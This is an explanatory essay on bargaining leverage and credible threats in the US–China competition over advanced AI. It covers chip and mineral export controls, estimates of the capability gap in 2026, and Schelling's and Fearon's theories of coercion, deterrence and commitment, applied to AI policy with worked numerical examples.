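# Bargaining leverage and credible threats in the international competition over advanced AI

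## What states compete over, and the basic terms of coercion

The United States and China lead in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government tries to shape what the other does with it. Some of that effort is ordinary trade and diplomacy. Much of the rest is coercion, which means getting another party to act, or refrain from acting, by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. The US government can hold back the computer chips that AI developers need, and the Chinese government can hold back minerals that carmakers, chipmakers and many other manufacturers depend on. Some strategists have proposed threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and others fear that a state that was falling behind might attack those projects outright. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of such threats in the 1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind.

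### The parties and what they want

The US government wants to keep the country's lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race took hold in American politics, and quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" To stay ahead, American officials want Chinese developers to have fewer advanced chips, while American industry still needs Chinese minerals. The officials also want to end unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models.

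The Chinese government wants access to the chips and the machines that make them, as well as foreign customers for Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them on their own computers. The House committee regards open release as a deliberate strategy. It cites an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and argues that cheap models will create a dependence that is hard to escape. The German broadcaster DW says instead that US curbs on high-end chips pushed Chinese firms towards cheaper, "good enough" models. Both accounts may be right. But a downloaded model gives its maker less leverage than a chip shipment does, because the maker cannot take it back. The maker can still withhold the next version, and the committee notes reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting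 foreign access to its most advanced models.

It is less clear how much the Chinese government wants to win a race to the most powerful AI imaginable. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to pursue one. If they are right, losing the chips that run everyday services might hurt it more than a threat against a distant superintelligence project. Both governments would also like restraint from the other side and safety from attack, but neither has stopped racing. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, September 2026) described the two countries as pressing ahead while voicing their own concerns about the risks.

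Four other governments matter because firms on their territory make things that nobody can quickly replace. Taiwan is home to TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, and the Taiwanese government's first concern is safety from a Chinese attack. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo warns that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed that American companies using TSMC's chips were nearing an AI breakthrough. The Netherlands and Japan make machinery for chip factories and want to keep selling it; in Triolo's account, US export rules drew both countries into the dispute against their will. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips, and Triolo says the restrictions have damaged both firms. South Korea also has a security interest. Attackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions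 in the early autumn of 2026, and the House committee cites public reports that they used a Chinese-made tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Private firms build the models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies build competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released one in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China's AI industry has no single point of failure. A threat against any one Chinese developer therefore puts only a small part of the country's capability at risk.

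These firms want customers, favourable rules and compute, meaning the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) that trains and runs AI models. Their interests do not always match their government's, or each other's. The American chip designer Nvidia developed its H20 processor so that it could keep selling in China under earlier US limits, while Anthropic has urged the US government to keep its chip controls strict. Stopping chip sales to China therefore reduces Nvidia's revenue and handicaps Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Observers disagree about how close Chinese developers are to the armed forces. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies with the most advanced models were civilian, with little or no link to the military. The House committee is far more suspicious, and devotes an annex of its report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

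### The supply chain

AI models depend on a long industrial chain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, all American, design AI processors. TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix supply the memory. The chip factories need machines from a small group of toolmakers. These are ASML in the Netherlands, whose equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and several Japanese firms. Further back in the chain, China is the dominant supplier of critical minerals and rare earth elements, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Finished chips go into data centres, where developers use them to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. The US government restricts chips and chipmaking tools. Triolo reports in The Cairo Review that by May 2025 the Chinese government had retaliated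 with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, and he expects that Western countries will have to rebuild entire supply chains for them.

### AI capability in late 2026

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1%. At OpenAI, a researcher's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do the equivalent of 5.7 working days of work each day, up from half a day.

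The article also has the most recent comparison of the two countries. On 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. The gap grew partly because a new version of the test gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for agents, which exposed Chinese weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering. But American models also improved faster. In little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. One likely reason is compute. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

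Other testers measure the gap in time, by finding the older American model that a new Chinese one can match. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model from June 2026 performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched an Anthropic model from February 2026. Two months before GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

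The lag is shorter in cyber tasks than elsewhere. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models trailed by four to five months on a set of narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The House committee reports that in September an American developer judged Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Mythos Preview is an American model that was deemed too dangerous for general release only five months before that. The committee concludes that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in this area any longer. But Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models in general could slip further, to as much as nine months behind.

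Some sources put the United States and China almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found in April that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 percent. The choice of test can produce such results, because a test on which every leading model scores near 100% cannot show which is ahead. In CAISI's data, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On the harder tests, most of the evidence from 2026 fits a Chinese lag of roughly four to nine months. The true American lead may be longer, because these comparisons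 mostly leave out models that the companies have not released.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

"Advanced AI" loosely means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the ones that developers expect to build next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is somewhat more definite. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, leaves the definition to each contributor, but most describe a system that can do valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work, with some autonomy. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend partly on the definition used. Many experts expect it within a decade, and a few writers hold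 that it is already here.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. Strategists worry most about reaching it through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. If that happened, an initial lead of a few months could become enormous.

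Such a lead might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the idea years before ChatGPT, though Triolo observes that Bostrom was not then writing about great-power competition. Scholars dispute whether any state could attain such an advantage. Those who think it possible imagine, for example, a superintelligence that defeats an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or designing a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, replies that defenders could use decoys, randomise their movements and keep key systems off networks, and that the attacker could never test its plan in the real world. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead before it becomes decisive. In the same collection, Karl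 Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack out of fear of a decisive advantage that was never technically possible.

### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from acting, from what Schelling called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, stop or undo something. The core of a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an attempt at deterrence, a warning that any bid for AI dominance will be met with sabotage. The Chinese government would be using compellence if it stopped rare earth exports and offered to resume them once the US government lifted its chip controls.

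A second distinction is between denial, which makes an action fail or seem likely to fail, and punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Mueller applies both to attacks on AGI projects. A government can use denial by hiding its data centres or hardening them so that a strike would probably achieve little. It can also use punishment by threatening to retaliate, so that an attacker who might well destroy a data centre would still lose more than it gained. Punishment, unlike denial, requires the victim to know who attacked. A missile strike is easy to trace, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay covert. Mueller also lists reassurance and rewards, which discourage attacks by making peace more attractive.

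The same act, such as ending all US sales of advanced AI chips to China, can fall under several of these headings. If the US government threatens to end sales should China blockade Taiwan, that is deterrence by punishment, and sales continue as long as there is no blockade. If it ends sales now and offers to restore them when China lifts its mineral bans, that is compellence, because the harm comes first and Chinese compliance would stop it. If it ends sales permanently and unconditionally so that Chinese developers cannot train the largest models, that is denial but not coercion, because nothing the Chinese government could do would restore sales. It is closer to what strategists call brute force, which means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent.

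Real policies mix these purposes. Triolo describes US chip controls mainly as an effort to slow China down, which is denial, but he also quotes supporters who hope to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which is compellence with a very distant deadline. Officials in Beijing see the same export rule whichever purpose it serves. They have a reason to negotiate if they think concessions would loosen it, but more reason to invest in Chinese chips if they think it will stay whatever they do.

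## Why the power to hurt is bargaining power

Schelling explained in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, why a harm can win concessions only if conceding would end it. The same reasoning applies to a chip ban.

### Schelling's argument

Schelling starts from the difference between brute force and coercion. Brute force succeeds if the state using it is stronger than whoever opposes it. Coercion depends on the threat of hurting, and hurting gains nothing directly. Burning a village does not bring in its harvest, so unless the attackers act for sport or revenge, they must be trying to influence somebody's behaviour. The ability to do harm is therefore something to trade with, or in Schelling's words, "the power to hurt is bargaining power". (Alexander Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska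 have since drawn on Schelling to argue that people discuss AI too much as an ethical matter.)

Whether an act such as a chip ban is brute force or coercion depends on its purpose. At Verdun in 1916, the German army killed French soldiers in enormous numbers. Schelling says this was brute force if the aim was to remove the French infantry as an obstacle, and coercion if the aim was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome surrender.

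Even a very strong state may need to coerce, because brute force can accomplish only what requires no cooperation. In Schelling's example, a policeman can knock a man out, but to get him to jail he uses a painful hold that eases as long as the man walks. Similarly, a government might wreck a rival's data centre without the rival's consent, but it needs the rival to cooperate if it wants to get inspectors into the rival's other data centres or keep the rival's mines shipping minerals for the next ten years.

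Strength also differs from the power to hurt in that opposing armies can cancel each other out, while two states may both be able to ruin each other, since one country's suffering does nothing to reduce the other's. For most of history, armies stood in the way of this kind of harm, so victory usually had to come before coercion. In the First World War, for example, the Germans could not reach most French civilians without first breaking through the Allied lines. Nuclear weapons removed that protection. Export bans and cyberattacks also bypass it, on a far smaller scale, because a government can use them against another country's economy without first beating its army.

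Schelling next argues that the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it back. People give in because they expect more pain, since giving in cannot undo what they have already suffered. He saw the atomic bomb on Hiroshima as a threat aimed at the survivors in Tokyo. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged by European standards, yet violence that was mostly unused made the Danes submit. A quiet period may therefore contain a good deal of coercion. This makes the effects of threats hard to count, because historians can see the threats that governments carried out more easily than the ones that worked.

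To use this power, a state must know what its opponent treasures and fears. The opponent must know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it, and must believe that complying will prevent it. It also matters whether the people who suffer are the ones who decide. When German aircraft bombed London in 1940, they terrified the people below, but Churchill's government saw the bombs mainly as a cause of inefficiency and was not going to change its policy over a few casualties. A chip ban could likewise seriously damage Chinese AI companies while the leadership in Beijing treated their losses as manageable.

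Finally, the two sides' interests must not be completely opposed. Schelling sees room for coercion when the coercer values the opponent's pain much less than what the opponent could do for the coercer, and when the opponent would rather comply than suffer. Both then prefer a deal. But if American officials valued a slower Chinese AI industry more than any concession China could offer, they would keep the chip ban whatever China offered, and there would be nothing to bargain about.

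### Fearon's bargaining range

Almost thirty years later, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) turned the idea that both sides prefer a deal into a simple model. Both sides lose something by fighting, so before a war starts there should be a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from fighting, plus a share of the losses they would avoid. Fearon asked why states go to war instead of agreeing to such a settlement.

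Suppose that states A and B must divide something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 10 and B 15. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting. B prefers any share above 25, which leaves A less than 75. Any division that gives A between 50 and 75 is therefore better than war for both, and this is called the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs, the range runs from 100*p* − *a* to 100*p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war that a settlement avoids.

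Now suppose B becomes able to do 20 more damage to A in a war, but no more likely to win it. A's expected result falls from 50 to 30, and the range becomes 30 to 75. The table compares this with two other changes.

| Situation | A's value for war | B's value for war | A's share in a settlement | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 25 | 50 to 75 | 62.5 |
| B can inflict 20 more on A | 30 | 25 | 30 to 75 | 52.5 |
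| B can inflict 20 more on A, but also loses 20 more | 30 | 5 | 30 to 95 | 62.5 |
| B's army improves, so that A's chance of winning falls to 0.4 | 30 | 45 | 30 to 55 | 42.5 |

The second and fourth rows illustrate Schelling's distinction with numbers. A better army moves both ends of the range in B's favour. A greater power to hurt moves only one end, by making A willing to accept worse terms. B would still accept the same poor terms as before, because its own prospects in a war have not improved.

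How much B gains therefore depends on where in the range the parties settle, which the range itself does not determine. If B can make a final offer that A must take or leave, B can push A's share down to 30, where previously it had to stop at 50. If A can make the final offer, A takes 75 in both situations and B gains nothing from its new weapon. Schelling (1980) described this difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. At any point in the range, at least one party would concede more rather than have no agreement, and the other party knows it, so "there is no resting place." He argued that the outcome depends on tactics, above all on who first manages to bind himself to a position.

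The model measures costs relative to the stakes, so the same physical damage counts as a smaller cost for a government that cares more about winning. A state that sees the AI race as a question of survival will therefore be hard to move with economic losses. "War" can also stand for other costly breakdowns, such as a cut-off of trade, as long as one can say what each side would expect from the breakdown. Economists use closely related models for labor strikes.

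*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) builds on the model in which the parties keep bargaining while they fight. It separates two abilities that earlier work had not distinguished. A state's ability to inflict harm affects how much it can demand, and its ability to endure harm affects how much it has to concede. France suffered about 400,000 casualties defending Verdun in 1916, but surrendered Paris in 1940 after about 90,000 deaths. Slantchev argues that by 1940 the French army could no longer hurt the Germans, so further suffering would have gained France nothing. In the summer of 1945 Japan still had more than two million men under arms, and its military leaders hoped to get better terms by inflicting heavy losses on an American invasion. He argues that they gave up that hope when the Soviet army destroyed their best forces in Manchuria. Slantchev offers these cases as illustrations, not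 proof, and many accounts give the atomic bombs a larger part in Japan's surrender. The cases do show why a state that is losing badly may still have bargaining power.

### Why bargaining still fails

Fearon gives two main reasons why states might fight even when a bargaining range exists. First, each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Second, the sides may be unable to commit to a deal because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. A rising state, for instance, can hardly make a credible promise not to ask for more once it is stronger.

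He considers a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided. He doubts this explains much, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A decisive strategic advantage in AI might look like an indivisible prize, because two rivals cannot both hold it. On Powell's reasoning, the obstacle would be that neither could trust the other to keep an agreement to forgo it.

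Private information can cause war. Suppose A knows everything in the example except B's cost of war, which might be 15 or 5. In the first case B would accept a demand for 75, and in the second it would fight over anything above 65. A could safely demand 65. But if A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is 15, demanding 75 yields 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 50 = 67.5 on average. That is more than 65, so A sensibly makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% risk of a war that neither side wants.

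B could try to prevent this by telling A what its costs are, but a B with high costs would also want A to think they are low. If A made smaller demands whenever B sounded tough, B would always sound tough, and A would learn nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little impression. Fearon concludes that a statement is informative only when it is costly in a way that would deter a bluffing state.

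*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) qualified this result. Fearon's B can only give way or fight, but in Trager's model a threatened state can also arm, find new allies or strike first. Even costless statements can then change what states believe about each other's intentions. A government that expects such reactions has some reason not to sound hostile unless it means it.

A state sometimes cannot prove its strength without revealing information that would help its opponent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japanese leaders had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. They might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of this. But the Russians would not have believed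 simple assertions, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prevent it.

Two objections limit what the theory can explain. Slantchev shows that fighting can happen even when both sides know everything. Many settlements may be possible, and if each side expects to get the worst one if it stops first, both may rationally keep fighting. He explains the Vietnam War partly this way. Two governments could keep up a mutual trade embargo for the same reason, long after both knew a better arrangement existed. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is therefore better at identifying what makes a breakdown more likely than at predicting one.

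### Why a rival's AI is hard to measure

Uncertainty about power is likely to be greater with AI than with most weapons. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. The important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and developers can copy code, hide it, or disclose only the parts that suit them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in the same volume that military and civilian AI systems often work identically. An inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

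Published test scores give only limited help, because the percentage of exam questions a system answers correctly does not translate into a probability of winning a conflict. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, makes this point in applying Fearon's model to a possible conflict between AI systems and people, and several of its points apply equally to two states. AI systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those in which their developers tested them. There is also almost no record of past conflicts to learn from, whereas generals who study an enemy's tanks know roughly what tanks have done before. Goldstein expects bluffing to have an unusually large effect when there is already so much doubt.

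How developers release their models also affects what a rival can observe. American government testers could measure GLM-5.2 directly because it was available to them. Neither country can run the same tests on a model that a developer in the other has not released. Some AI capabilities also become weaker when shown, as Japan's war plan would have. If a state revealed a software flaw to prove it could break into a rival's power grid, the rival would know what to repair.

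Fearon's theory suggests that if two governments have the same information and are equally unsure what it means, they can in principle still agree on the odds and strike a bargain. The danger arises when one side knows something the other does not, or when people draw different conclusions from evidence that is hard to interpret. Fearon would count the second problem as a limit on rationality, outside his strict explanation, but both are common with AI.

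Kreps proposes to reduce the uncertainty with tools such as compute tracking, hardware audits and energy measurements. These could show roughly how large a training effort was, but not how good the resulting model is or what its owner plans to do with it. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. She also argues that fast, visible progress would be safer than a long period of ambiguity. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. The difficulty of measuring rivals' capabilities does not settle that dispute, since a faster race might leave governments even less time to find out what their rivals have.

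### What leverage is

Leverage is the ability to harm the other side if it refuses a demand, at a loss to oneself that one is willing to bear. A state has leverage over a particular party, through a particular harm. The size of the leverage is the difference between what the target would suffer if it refused and what it would suffer if it complied. Suppose a supplier's cut-off would cause its customer a loss of 20, and complying would avoid the whole loss. A customer that is sure the supplier will act should be willing to make a concession it values at up to 20. If the customer thinks there is only an even chance that the supplier will act, the figure falls to 10.

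Fearon uses the term in much this sense when he discusses oil. In his account, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait to prevent the rise of a dominant producer that would have had "considerable bargaining leverage" because Americans relied on oil. Such a producer could have charged higher prices, though Fearon did not expect it to invade the United States.

Leverage differs from capability, wealth and influence. Capability is what a state's technology and forces can do. It becomes leverage only when the state can use it, or withhold its benefits, depending on how the other side responds. Wealth may help a state withstand the losses from a dispute, but Schelling warned that money, skill and military strength can sometimes be handicaps in bargaining. For example, donors may give aid to a government too weak to collect its own taxes but refuse it to a more competent one. Influence is the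 broadest of these ideas and includes any way of changing what others do. A country can have influence because others admire it, copy its standards or find its arguments convincing, even if it cannot punish them for ignoring it.

A state that sells the world's best AI model to everyone, and will not withhold it from anyone, gets no leverage from the model's availability. It has capability, and probably wealth and influence as well, but a foreign government that refuses its demands keeps its access to the model and so loses nothing by refusing. This is true whether the developer has already released the model for download or the government is unwilling to give up the revenue. Foreign officials who wrongly feared a cut-off might still give way, but then the state would be benefiting from a bluff. The same state could also have leverage of another kind, for example if it were willing to use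 the model for cyberattacks.

A supplier that would lose as much as its customer from a cut-off can still have leverage, because the definition requires only that the supplier be willing to bear its loss. A supplier that cares much more about the dispute may well be willing. The Vietnamese communists fought on although they expected to lose many more soldiers than they killed, and Slantchev attributes their success largely to the losses they could still inflict. In the third row of the table, where the losses are equal, the bargaining range widens from 50–75 to 30–95, but its midpoint stays the same. Mutual dependence therefore makes a breakdown worse for both sides without favouring either, and the customer also has leverage if it is willing to stop buying. A supplier that would never accept such a loss over the issue in question has no leverage on that issue, however much the customer would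 suffer.

In the remaining case, the harm will fall whatever the target does. Such harm gives no leverage, however large it is, because the target suffers just as much after complying as after refusing. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun a man, "but it gives him no choice". In most real cases, complying would avoid only some of the harm. If a chip ban does 20 units of harm to a country, and its officials believe that even full compliance would remove only 5, the ban gives 5 units of leverage. The other 15 may still weaken the country, but they give its officials no reason to concede.

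## What makes a threat credible

A threat or promise is credible to the extent that its target believes the other side will carry it out. Threats often lack credibility because carrying them out would usually hurt the threatener too. Once a threat has failed to change the target's behaviour, acting on it may bring the threatener only that harm. A supplier that threatens a cut-off has leverage only if it is willing to bear its own losses, and the threat works only if the customer believes it is willing.

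### A threat as a two-move game

Suppose a country that exports minerals threatens to stop shipments to a customer unless the customer lifts its controls on chip sales. The customer either complies or refuses. If it refuses, the exporter then either stops shipments or backs down.

| Outcome | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer complies | +10 | −10 |
| The customer refuses and the supplier backs down | 0 | 0 |
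| The customer refuses and the supplier cuts off the minerals | −20 | −50 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move. After a refusal, the supplier gets 0 by backing down and −20 by carrying out the threat, so it backs down. The customer can work this out in advance, so it refuses. The threat fails even though a cut-off would hurt the customer five times as much as complying would. Raising the customer's loss to 500 would not make the threat credible, because the supplier would still prefer 0 to −20.

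Schelling reserves the word "threat" for cases like this, in which people say they will do something they would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. A "warning" announces what the speaker would want to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. Suppose a shortage at home changed the table so that the supplier would gain 5 by keeping its minerals after a refusal. The supplier would then need no commitment (a step that binds it to act). It would only have to convince the customer that the shortage was real.

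The same distinction explains why governments put more effort into some promises of defence than others. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on how rivals might escape an AI arms race, recommends warnings where possible. A government could warn its rival that an unrestrained race risks destroying both countries, which may be more credible and less provocative than threatening punishment. This works only if the rival's officials come to agree about the danger.

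A supplier that cannot give a warning has to change its own incentives to make a threat credible. Suppose it finds a way to lose 25 if it backs down. After a refusal, it would then prefer the cut-off, at −20, to backing down, at −25. The customer sees this and complies, so the supplier gains 10 and incurs neither loss. If the supplier stood to lose only 15 by backing down, it would still back down after a refusal and end up worse off than if it had made no threat.

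A threatened cut-off can work even if it would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling reasoned that a target that is sure the threatener will act compares only its own outcomes from complying and refusing. He therefore rejected some game theorists' assumption that a plausible threat must hurt the target more. Pedestrians, for example, can stop trucks by walking out in front of them, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian more than the driver.

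### Ways to bind oneself

The simplest way to make a threat credible is to remove the option of retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it must fight if the enemy advances, and an enemy who knows this must decide whether he wants that fight. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off the mainland, where they could hardly have evacuated under fire. Schelling thought this was shrewd because it committed Chiang to defending the island and left the US government with little choice but to help him.

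Governments can also take the decision away from the people most likely to back down. A 1949 Norwegian directive required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Automated retaliation would extend the same idea. A reputation for recklessness may have a similar effect, since a fanatic does not compare −20 with 0. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling accepted that such displays can impress people, but doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep them up for long.

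A tripwire is a small force that cannot win but whose destruction would draw in a much larger one. About 7,000 American soldiers were stationed in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and their deaths would make it impossible for the US government not to respond. The garrison made an American response closer to automatic, when the US might otherwise have chosen not to defend a distant city.

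More often, governments stake their reputation. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan). In Schelling's reading, this public promise strengthened an existing obligation by making it more damaging to break. Such commitments depend on one another. If the United States had abandoned Berlin under pressure, Soviet leaders might have stopped believing its promises elsewhere, so the US government had a reason to stay that had little to do with the city. But Schelling warned that a resolution for every small territory would "cheapen the currency", because a government can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things.

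Public commitments are also hard to drop when circumstances change. By 1958 American officials regretted their involvement with Quemoy and could find no graceful way out. The commitment would have been worth little if they could have ended it with a few words.

### Red lines and gradual pressure

A red line is an explicit statement of which act will bring a response. The target then knows what to avoid, and whoever drew the line would be embarrassed to back down if the target crossed it. The boundary of West Berlin worked well because it was a definite line with Western troops behind it. Western obligations to Berlin as a whole were vaguer, so when the Wall went up, Western governments could interpret them as not requiring force. Schelling suspects that Soviet leaders had expected this.

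The drawback of a clear line is that it suggests everything short of it is allowed, so a rival can go right up to it. In a 1950 speech, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded later that year, and many people blamed the speech, though Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that it had influenced the decision.

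Rivals can also erode a red line in small steps, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. No single step seems worth a fight. Limited attacks on AI projects could pose the same problem, since major retaliation for a few hours' disruption at one data centre would look disproportionate. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues expect credible threats to be difficult to establish against such attacks. Red lines on AI development itself would face a similar problem, because progress is gradual.

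A government can be vague about which actions would trigger a response. President Eisenhower said that an attack on Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like a prelude to an attack on Formosa. Vagueness invites rivals to probe, but they may probe less if the government has sometimes reacted when it did not need to.

Compellence has further difficulties. A government that wants a rival to change something usually has to act first and keep going until the rival gives way, whereas one that wants to deter can make its threat and leave the rival to choose whether to trigger it. The compelling government therefore needs a form of pressure that it can bear for long enough. It also needs a deadline, or the rival can keep putting off compliance. Finally, it must say how much compliance is enough, because a demand to go back, unlike a demand to stop,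 leaves open how far.

Withholding supplies avoids some of these difficulties. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it withdrew. The French gave way. Schelling explains that a cut-off does little damage on the first day and gives the target no dramatic act to answer with force, so it can work even against a target that has committed itself to fight. Bans on exporting chips and minerals have the same advantage, but a target that can find another supplier in time, as the French could not, has less reason to concede.

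### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorts costly signals by when the government bears the cost. A leader ties his hands by creating a cost he will bear only if he backs down. The usual example is an audience cost, the political damage he suffers at home if he makes a public threat and then retreats. A leader sinks costs by incurring a cost at the start that he cannot recover, for instance by mobilising troops.

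In the mineral dispute, a penalty of 25 for backing down makes the supplier prefer a cut-off after a refusal. The other kind of signal, spending 12 in advance, lowers both payoffs equally, to −12 for backing down and −32 for a cut-off, so the supplier still prefers to back down.

Sunk costs can nevertheless reveal what a government already intends. Suppose the customer does not know whether the supplier is determined to carry out its threat or is bluffing, and that a determined supplier values the concession at 30 and a bluffer at 10. If the customer gives in whenever it sees the supplier spend 12, a determined supplier gains 18 overall, but a bluffer would lose 2 and so does not spend it. The customer can then safely treat the spending as evidence that the threat is real. If spending 5 were enough, both kinds of supplier would do it, and the customer could not tell them apart.

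In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and they do better by tying their hands. But many real measures combine the two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but also ties the leader's hands, because it raises the state's chance of winning a war and so makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible. Stockpiling minerals before a trade dispute probably works in a similar way, because the government has spent the money and has also made a cut-off easier to endure.

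### The threat that leaves something to chance

None of these devices makes it believable that a government would deliberately start a catastrophe that would destroy it too. Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of catastrophe. The government takes a step that might lead to disaster through accident, panic or misunderstanding, and the danger falls only if the other side complies. It does not have to persuade anyone that it would choose disaster. But the outcome must really be partly beyond its control, because the other side would expect a government that kept the final decision to choose safety.

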